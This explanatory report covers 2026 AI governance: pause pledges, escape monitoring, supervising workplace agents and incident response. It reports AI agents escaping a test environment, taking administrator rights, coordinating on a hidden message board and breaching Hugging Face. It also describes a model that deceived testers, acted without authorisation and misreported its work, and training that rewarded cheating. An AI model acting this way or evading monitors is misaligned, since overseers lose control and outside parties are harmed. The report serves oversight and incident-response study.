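| Staff would stop an escape before it did damage | Monitors caught 95 of 100 staged escapes within 30 minutes | A higher miss rate, or an escape that does damage within minutes |
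| The model rarely tries to escape | It tried in 1 of 10,000 test tasks | Signs that it recognises tests and behaves better in them |

The claims also have to hold together. Suppose that a model gets out in 1 run in 100, and that monitors miss 1 escape in 20, as in the table. The chance of an undetected escape would then be:

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

But multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A model capable enough to escape may also be able to hide from the monitors. If it evades them in half of its escapes, the chance of an undetected escape rises to 1 in 200. Staged escapes by less capable models would not reveal this, so a reviewer should ask who or what staged them.

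In September, one of OpenAI's models reached the internet, which refuted the claim that containment was complete, though the quick alert supported the claim about monitoring. Before a run starts, a developer should write down which of these results would end it. Otherwise, staff under pressure can dismiss each failure on the grounds that another layer of protection worked.

thezvi thinks that OpenAI's proposal would be a great improvement but doubts that it would be enough for much more capable systems. A list of known risks leaves out the ones that nobody has thought of. He also wants any attempt by a model to do something forbidden to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. That would be a cheap and valuable addition, because blocked attempts are some of the best evidence about what a model tends to do.

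### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

A condition binds a developer only if the developer keeps to it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause if it lacked those measures. The company dropped this unconditional pledge in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

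Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, it said, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

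In Anthropic's current policy, the promise to delay covers two situations. Both concern models that cross the automated-research threshold.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

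Anthropic has not promised to pause if a careless rival is close behind, or if it can't tell how careful its rivals are. These are probably the most likely situations and among the most dangerous. The company says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but an outsider could not accuse it of breaking a promise if it went ahead.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on others, it could have said so from the start. The complaint is fair, because employees, customers and politicians may have relied on the original wording. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, namely one in which a pause would make the world less safe.

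In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure protected nobody, and it was better to admit this early. The new policy also requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as risky. The claim that a pause would make the world less safe is the weak point, because Anthropic benefits from believing it and also judges whether it is true.

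Under the current rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same people therefore set the conditions and decide whether the company has met them.

OpenAI also has an escape clause. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Clauses like this can gradually weaken standards, because if one company relaxes a rule in response to a rival, the rival can cite that change to justify relaxing a rule of its own.

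### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times in 2026 without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

| What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason | Who decided | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have Critical hacking ability | OpenAI named nobody | Yes, after two weeks |
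| August: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | To test safeguards on smaller runs first | OpenAI named nobody | Yes, on 28 August |
| September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, and one had reached a public chatbot | OpenAI named nobody | Yes, after 11 days |
| September: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | OpenAI named nobody, though Saachi Jain explained the decision | No, OpenAI scrapped the release |

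The August pauses are the best evidence that a published threshold can influence a developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra's possible Critical rating as one of two reasons for slowing down, and the framework requires safeguards during development at that level. OpenAI began to act before confirming the rating, and reported great cost and long delays. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date on which the largest run restarted.

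But the attack on Hugging Face was the other reason, so it is unclear whether the threshold would have been enough by itself. OpenAI also admitted that it needed to go beyond its framework.

The condition for ending the September pause was vaguer. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI did not say how much confidence it needed, what evidence would provide it or who would judge, so when training resumed, outsiders could not check whether the company had met its condition.

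OpenAI paused training of some models, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its permissions, and that it sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions.

Neither fault falls under the three kinds of capability the 2025 framework tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI seems to have held the model to an internal standard that it had not published as a condition of release. It deserves credit for acting on what it found, but outsiders can't tell when a company lowers a standard they haven't seen.

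Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its own work, so safety and profit called for roughly the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people.

### Pacing the industry

Developers' public statements suggest that each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. Whether trust would be enough depends on what a developer gains by racing while the others slow down. In an invented example where two developers score how good each outcome is for them, each gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone.

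If racing against a slower rival has a payoff of 2.5, both companies prefer to slow down together and need only good evidence that the other is complying. If the payoff is 4, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement will hold only with penalties. The companies talk as if the payoff were 2.5, but their commitments to buy computing power suggest it may be closer to 4.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve frontier models more slowly, and promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected the replies. Altman agreed and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind liked the direction but thought the details needed work. Others in the industry replied that companies should get the engineering right instead of slowing down.

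Amodei himself saw limits to the idea. He wrote that democracies feel they need to stay ahead of China, and he thought the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have inspected each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites. But training runs are easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count.

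Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may object when competitors agree to hold back their products. thezvi thinks this problem disappears if companies slow down in response to a law or a lawsuit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

By 1 December, the discussion had moved on to what the industry should limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed each set level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this.

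OpenAI favours setting the levels by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

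These gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model that matched much larger reasoning models when it used more compute for each answer. The model's perplexity would have stayed the same, so a limit based on perplexity alone would not have detected the improvement.

The same report mentions that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, so the delay is an example of pacing rather than of a safety condition stopping a model.

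### When checking takes longer than building

Pacing matters partly because checks take time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that the team had defined beforehand.

Suppose each model takes 4 weeks to build and 6 to check. One team builds the models one after another, and a second team checks them in the same order.

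| Model | Building ends | Checking begins | Checking ends | Delay before the finished model is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 4 | Week 4 | Week 10 | 6 weeks |
| 2 | Week 8 | Week 10 | Week 16 | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Week 12 | Week 16 | Week 22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | Week 16 | Week 22 | Week 28 | 12 weeks |
| 5 | Week 20 | Week 28 | Week 34 | 14 weeks |
| 6 | Week 24 | Week 34 | Week 40 | 16 weeks |

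Each model waits two weeks longer than the one before, because checking takes two weeks longer than building:

delay for model n = 6 + 2 × (n − 1) weeks

Managers can respond to the queue by releasing models unchecked, shortening the checks or hiring a second team. If the two teams checked alternate models, the queue would disappear and every model would wait 6 weeks.

A second team would not solve the whole problem, however. The check on model 1 ends in week 10, when model 2 is already finished and model 3 is half built. If the checkers discover that a flaw in the training method taught model 1 to deceive its users, both later models may have learned to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this accumulation of unresolved findings "review debt". They treat the gap between the time to build a model and the time to check it as a warning, not a measure of safety, because the length of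 a review does not show whether it caught the main danger.

Developers can shorten the delay by checking a model while they train it. OpenAI partly does this with its reviews between stages. Developers can also have AI do more of the checking, but somebody then has to check that AI.

The surest way to prevent review debt is a rule that a developer may not start its next model until specified checks on the previous one are complete. In the example, each model would then take 10 weeks from start to finish, and the developer would produce about 5 a year instead of 13. Few companies would accept that while a rival continued at full speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask each developer to publish its two figures and its rule now, and leave binding enforcement to a later contract.

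## Supervising AI agents at work inside an organisation

Human review also falls behind when agents do everyday work. An organisation can start another agent in seconds, but it may need months to hire and train another reviewer. Developers face this problem once a model meets their conditions for internal use, and so do the banks, hospitals and public offices that buy agents. Developers can deal with it more easily because they can retrain a model that keeps exceeding its authority, whereas a bank has to ask its supplier. People can also find it hard to escape the effects of a mistake by a hospital or public office. A hospital agent that books the wrong appointment can delay someone's treatment, and a person wrongly refused a grant usually has no other office to try.

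### From registration to expiry

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out much of the procedure for putting an agent to work. The table applies the steps, with invented details, to the agent that clears a bank's backlog of loan applications.

| Step | What the bank does | What it costs | How neglect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
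| 1. Register the agent | Gives it a unique identity in a central list | A search for agents that staff have already started | Nobody can say how many agents are running |
| 2. Name its owner | Makes Ana Ruiz, head of lending operations, answerable for it | Her time, which limits how many agents she can own | It follows instructions from someone who has left |
| 3. Write down its task and limits | Lets it request documents and draft decisions on loans up to €20,000 | Days of drafting, and useful jobs that it may not do | After a mistake, staff argue about whether it had permission |
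| 4. Grant the least access that suffices | Lets it read loan files but not payroll, and gives it no way to send payments | Work that waits while somebody asks for more access | It holds permissions that it hasn't used for months |
| 5. Separate requesting from approving | Has Ruiz's team request new permissions and the security team grant them | A second person's time, and some delay | The same name appears in both boxes |
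| 6. Record its actions | Logs what it did, when and on whose behalf | Storage, protection for customers' data, and people to read the logs | The log shows only a shared account, and nobody has opened it |
| 7. End its authority on a date | Lets its permissions lapse on 30 June unless Ruiz renews them | Renewal reviews, and an interruption if she forgets | Agents stay active after their project has finished |

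IMDA wants a central system to issue every agent's identity, so that agents can't multiply unnoticed. IMDA would let the bank tie each identity to a person, a department or even a supervising agent. The bank should insist on a person, because a department is too vague and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want a named person to be responsible for the standing instructions that agents carry out, since an agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has left the role. When Ruiz changes jobs, the bank should stop her agents unless a successor accepts them.

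Limits are weaker if they exist only as instructions to the agent. IMDA prefers controls that make a forbidden action impossible, so the bank should cut off the agent's access to the payments system rather than just tell it not to make payments. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This stops a clerk from using an agent to read the directors' email, but a director could still give an agent more access than its task requires, so somebody has to check what the task needs.

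Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, combines several of the steps in its own payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms and logs the attempt. The authority expires automatically after one payroll cycle. Like the other cases in IMDA's framework, this is the company's own description, so it is more reliable evidence of what the firm says it does than of how well it works.

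The bank has to separate requesting from approving for individual actions as well as for permissions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. But the approver normally seems to be the engineer who gave it the task. That engineer can catch the agent's mistakes, but this check doesn't guard against a dishonest engineer. When the loan manager wants his relatives' loans approved, the bank needs a second person who gains nothing from the loans to make the decision.

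Deployers have less control over agents that come inside software they have bought. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default confines each supplier's agents to that supplier's own system, because their behaviour across several systems may not have been tested. This is less convenient, because an agent in MSD's sales software can't fetch a figure from its accounts. IMDA suggests asking suppliers for logs and for separate credentials for each agent, and giving the agent less to do if the supplier can't provide them.

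### How use changes what the organisation has approved

A register entry describes an agent as it was when somebody wrote the entry. In their work on generative AI, Schneider and colleagues argue that the scope of governance is now "endogenous to use", meaning that users partly create what the organisation has to govern. Users can change a system's behaviour, purpose and risks through their instructions and the documents they supply, without changing the underlying model. For example, someone who tells a chatbot to translate every message into German has in effect built a translation service without buying, programming or registering anything.

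An approval can stop describing what an agent does without anyone breaking its terms. Suppose the bank approves its agent in January to summarise loan files. In February, an officer gives it a folder of old decisions and asks it to recommend whatever the bank would have done before. The model and its permissions haven't changed, but the agent may now repeat years of unfair refusals. In March, the officer shares the instruction with 40 colleagues, and his experiment becomes the bank's lending practice.

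People often use AI in ways their organisations don't allow. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by Gillespie and colleagues, in which more than 44% reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. The figure doesn't show how serious the breaches were, and it covers AI in general, not only agents. Still, a manager who relies only on the list of approved purposes to learn how AI is used will probably miss a lot.

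The claim about use is a theoretical argument from a literature review, and Schneider and colleagues did not measure how much use changes risk. The claim is also only partly new, because employees have long built important calculations in spreadsheets that the IT department approved only as office software. With agents, users need no formulas, and what they build can act by itself. Users still don't create everything about an agent. In the example, the officer could change what the agent recommended but could not give it access to payroll.

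Approval in advance therefore still works for access and hard limits. It works badly as a judgement that the agent is safe, because that depends on what people later ask it to do. The bank could approve the agent for a fixed period and look at it again early if:

- the supplier changes the model;
- somebody connects a new tool or source of data;
- its work begins to affect a new group of people;
- staff start sharing an instruction that one of them wrote;
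- the volume of work rises sharply.

Schneider and colleagues call this kind of watching "scope monitoring". They note that providers may retire a model within a year, after which somebody has to test whether old instructions still work with its replacement. The bank shouldn't require approval for every instruction, because staff would find that intolerable and turn to private accounts. It could instead let them experiment freely in a closed test area with invented customers, and ask for approval once an instruction affects a real customer.

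### How many people it takes to check

In 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If we assume that each agent takes 20 actions a day that matter enough to check, and that a reviewer can check 200 a day, checking them all would take about 3,000 reviewers.

30,000 × 20 = 600,000 actions a day

600,000 ÷ 200 = 3,000 reviewers

An organisation with 30 reviewers could check 6,000 actions a day, or 1% of the total. If agents did ten bad things that day, and the reviewers picked actions at random, their chance of seeing at least one would be:

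1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

The organisation would need about 200 reviewers for a 50% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and about 620 for a 90% chance. Even with 620, the reviewers would probably see only one or a few of them.

Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Making 200 checks in an eight-hour day leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and the result depends on reviewers recognising every bad action they see. If they recognise half, the 30 reviewers' chance falls to about 5%. The result also depends on the ten bad actions being independent. If one faulty agent took all ten, and reviewers read everything that 300 agents had done instead of checking single actions, they would have only a 1% chance of choosing that agent, but if they did choose it, they would find all ten.

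Random checks work much better for common faults. If one action in a hundred were wrong, 6,000 checks would turn up about 60 examples, enough to estimate how often the fault occurs and to look for a cause. Small deployers can also check everything more easily. A hospital department with 20 agents would need only two reviewers to do so, although their salaries might exceed what the agents save.

Checking an agent's work sometimes takes much longer than the work itself. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, reports that its agents cut the time a financial institution needed to complete a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Such questionnaires usually contain hundreds of questions. A person who spent 2.4 minutes checking each of 300 answers would need 12 hours, or 48 times as long as the agents took. The whole task would then take just over 12 hours instead of 15 minutes,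 which is still far less than 100 hours.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agents' work is impractical at scale. It suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Suppose a rule flags 5,000 of the 600,000 actions as risky, such as deletions and messages to outsiders. Thirty reviewers could check all of these beforehand and still have time to check a random 1,000 of the rest. If six of the ten bad actions were in the risky group, the reviewers would see all six. They would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the other four, so finding bad actions depends almost entirely on the rule. The random sample is still useful because, over some months, it can show what kinds of bad action the rule misses.

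Dayos, a business software company, used a rule of this kind when its agent took over internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

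However, the scores can be wrong. Dayos classes password resets as harmless and fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever he has read. People whose work is held up by approvals have a reason to keep the list of risky actions short, so others should decide what goes on it.

An AI reviewer can check every action, but when bad actions are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose agents take about 600,000 actions a day, ten of them bad, and the reviewer catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would raise about 6,009 alarms a day, enough to occupy all 30 people, and only one in 668 would be real. Anyone who had dismissed several hundred false alarms that week would be likely to dismiss the real one too. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good actions,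 it would raise about 609 alarms a day, which three or four people could handle, and one in 68 would be real. Before buying such a system, a manager should ask how often it flags good actions as well as how many bad ones it catches.

### What happens to human checking as the volume grows

The arithmetic holds only if reviewers stay alert. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes that less likely, especially when a system has been reliable. After approving 5,000 correct payments, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. As agents improve and make fewer mistakes, reviewers find it harder to keep looking for them.

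*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached it after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of proposed changes. The number of proposed changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

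| Share of code changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A colleague reviewed it and commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| A colleague approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

If the 89% applied to the original volume, the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The company kept human review, but later began to let some changes through with only an AI check and an automatic approval.

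These figures are compatible with automation bias but don't prove it. The reviewers may have had too little time, or they may have been right to trust the code. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that merely reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion and received slightly more comments, so reviewers weren't just approving them without scrutiny. However, these measures can miss defects that take months to appear. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools.

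*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study of public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 80% of changes with no sign of AI had a formal review by another person. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who appeared to automate most, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

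In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the task, let it write review comments without a person involved. Of those who received or looked at AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, which is reassuring if they described their habits accurately. The survey also suggests that developers turn to AI because they have too much to review, but it doesn't show that AI solves that problem.

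Human involvement may also be less independent than it appears. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which many AI-written changes received no review and people often steered the agent instead of judging its work independently. Someone who has spent an hour telling an agent how to solve a problem will find it hard to notice that the approach was wrong. A colleague who wasn't involved has a better chance, which is another reason to separate the people who request work from those who approve it.

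All of this evidence comes from software, where tests catch many errors and teams can usually undo a bad change. A hospital or a benefits office may have neither advantage. Staff there may review more carefully because they know a patient or a claimant could suffer, so human review might drop less, but any drop would matter more.

### When the supervisor has only the title

Suppose Tom Beck, who works for Ruiz, has to approve 200 of the agent's draft loan decisions a day. He sees a short summary the agent has written, his manager expects an empty queue by evening, and only the IT department can pause the agent. One day the agent misreads a foreign payslip, and the bank lends money to someone who can't repay it. The log records that Beck approved the loan after 40 seconds, but nothing about the manager who set the quota or the executive who decided that one reviewer was enough.

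Beck looks responsible but had little control. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a person needs information, authority, independence and time to exercise control. Beck saw a summary instead of the payslip, could refuse a single loan but not stop the agent, answered to the manager who wanted the queue cleared, and had 2.4 minutes per decision. Punishing him would not make the next reviewer better at the job. It might suit his superiors, who could blame human error and leave the quota unchanged.

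A milder form of this can occur in a well-designed process. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents read customers' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. The agents can't start work on their own or make decisions, and people validate the result. These limits are sensible, but if the validators read only the memo, the agents largely determine which facts the validators consider. Schneider and colleagues describe the resulting tension, in which influence shifts towards the AI's output while the experts keep the formal right to decide.

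An organisation can make Beck's review more than a formality by giving him the payslip as well as the summary, letting him pause the agent without asking anyone, and recording his workload beside his approvals. It must also make someone else answerable for that workload. PwC Singapore takes a similar approach with agents that draft reports. Specialists check the drafts, but the owner of each use remains accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight. Under this arrangement, Ruiz would have to explain why Beck had 200 decisions a day at the bank.

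IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is good, and a quick response may reflect a quota rather than carelessness. To check whether reviewers catch mistakes, the bank could add invented applications with known errors to the queue. If Beck catches 18 of 20, his approval is good evidence that an application is sound. If he catches four, the bank should reduce his workload and test him again to find out whether the reviewer or the job is at fault.

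### Guidance from Singapore, NIST and ISO

Singapore's framework offers organisations the most detailed outside guidance on agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are more influential on security and management standards, but their material is less useful for supervising agents day to day.

| Source | Latest version | What it offers a deployer | Main limitation |
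|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Version 1.5, May 2026, updated on 5 June | Steps for risk assessment, identity, permissions, human approval and monitoring, with company cases | Few results that outsiders have checked |
| NIST, agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026 | Existing standards that could identify agents and control their access | A proposal for a project, not finished guidance |
| NIST, security controls | Project page updated on 20 October 2026 | Planned sets of controls for single agents and for several working together | Both sets still only proposed |
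| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | General procedures for managing AI | Not written for agents |

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry, announced the framework's first version in January as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Within four months, IMDA revised the framework using comments from more than 60 companies. The revision added rejection rates and response times as warning signs, and discussed what happens when staff lose the skills that agents have taken over. Companies that sell or use agents probably know best where the practical problems are, but they also have an interest in guidance that doesn't slow them down much.

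NIST's work starts from a narrower question, how a computer system can identify which agent is acting and what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and was open for comment until 2 April. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the project would also look at auditing agents and at non-repudiation, keeping proof of who did something so that they can't later deny it. The project would support the steps on registration, access and records, but it wouldn't establish how many decisions a bank should give a reviewer.

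The identity project is one of several. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes a wider programme on industry standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's AI centre also planned sessions to hear about obstacles in finance, health care and education, which suggests the centre knew its guidance had to reach ordinary deployers.

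NIST has been slow to develop security controls for AI agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists planned adaptations of its general catalogue of security controls, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. More than a year after the project began, the only outline available for download covered predictive AI, such as the bank's old loan model. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order had told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but what the controls covered did not change.

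ISO/IEC 42001 can help an organisation that has no procedures for managing AI, but Schneider and colleagues class it as a generic standard that predates generative AI. A bank that already follows it could add Singapore's steps for each agent and leave room in its register for any identity standards that come out of NIST's work. The bank would still have to work out for itself how many reviewers it needs.

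## Responding when an AI system causes an incident

Some harmful actions will get past an organisation's reviewers, however many it has. The organisation therefore needs a procedure for incidents, which are events where an AI system harms somebody or exceeds its authority, or tries to do either.

### Six tasks and who should own them

Responding to an incident involves six tasks. The organisation should name an owner for each in advance, because arguing about ownership during an incident takes time that could be spent stopping it. The table lists suggested owners at a developer and at a bank that uses agents.

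| Task | Owner at a developer | Owner at a bank | The task is complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The head of the monitoring shift | The manager responsible for the agent | Somebody has accepted the alert and recorded what it could mean |
| Contain | An incident commander who can stop any model | The security officer on duty | The agent, its copies and anything it left behind can no longer act |
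| Tell those affected | A senior lawyer who doesn't run the system | The compliance officer | They know enough to protect themselves |
| Investigate | Someone outside the team that ran the system, who reports to the board | Internal auditors, with logs from the supplier | The findings explain people's decisions as well as the agent's |
| Correct | The executive in charge of the work | The executive in charge of lending | Testers have looked for other routes to the same harm and found none |
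| Publish | The chief executive, once a board committee has checked the account | The chief executive | Other organisations can look for the same fault |

Several of these tasks overlap. The incident commander should stop the agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved, and the lawyer should warn people before the investigation ends. Containing an incident can also hinder the investigation, because deleting an agent's files may destroy evidence. In a small organisation one person may have to do several jobs, but whoever ran the agent shouldn't lead the investigation.

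Organisations can rehearse their response to an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants acted out a loss of control at a frontier developer. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, it concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do, and OpenAI had the same problem in reality a year after the exercises.

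### From a note in May to the reports of August

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

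Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. A message board grows from such notes. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this and some of the message-board activity. |
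| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board. They advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Responders find that agents have obtained administrator rights, and rebuild the service. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
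| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the connection. It tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |
| 5 August | OpenAI researchers describe the message board at a security conference. |
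| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside investigators publish theirs. |

An agent left the first stray file on the shared service on 20 April, before the message board existed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents using the board between 7 and 13 July.

### Signals that nobody connected

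OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. In May an internal team noticed agents on the message board and on the internet. In June on-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the board. In July responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

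The June alert is the most instructive because a person looked at it, understood much of it and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the evaluation asked agents to hack, so the activity that triggered the alert may have looked like the test working as planned. The message board was harder to explain that way because the agents were supposed to be working separately. An alert rule for such a test should therefore flag behaviour that the test didn't call for, even if everything else seems ordinary.

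What the on-call staff knew did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. According to OpenAI's report, more than a week later those leaders still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They were deciding how to repair the service without knowing what the agents had been using it for.

The incident was hard to handle partly because it fit no established category. A security specialist would see a compromised server and look for the weakness, while a researcher who studies model behaviour would see agents cooperating without permission and ask where they had learned to do it. OpenAI admits that such behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. Its account identifies three groups that each saw part of the problem, but nobody responsible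 for combining what they saw.

The company now plans to set written triggers for escalation, graded by severity, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. With these in place, the responder on 27 June would not have had to decide whether the message board was worrying enough to mention.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it again at 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after evaluations resumed. The engineers had closed the route that the agents had used before and removed the credentials they had shared, but the agents found another route.

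The repair left the agents' reasons for leaving in place. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and some may have been impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Removing the unsolvable tasks might have helped more than adding another security control. OpenAI also later found that training had rewarded its models for cheating and for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access, which made them more likely to do so again. The agents that found the new way to leave messages on 8 July were based on the research model and had been in training while the first message board was open. Delay is risky with a system like this because it can learn from an incident while the incident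 continues.

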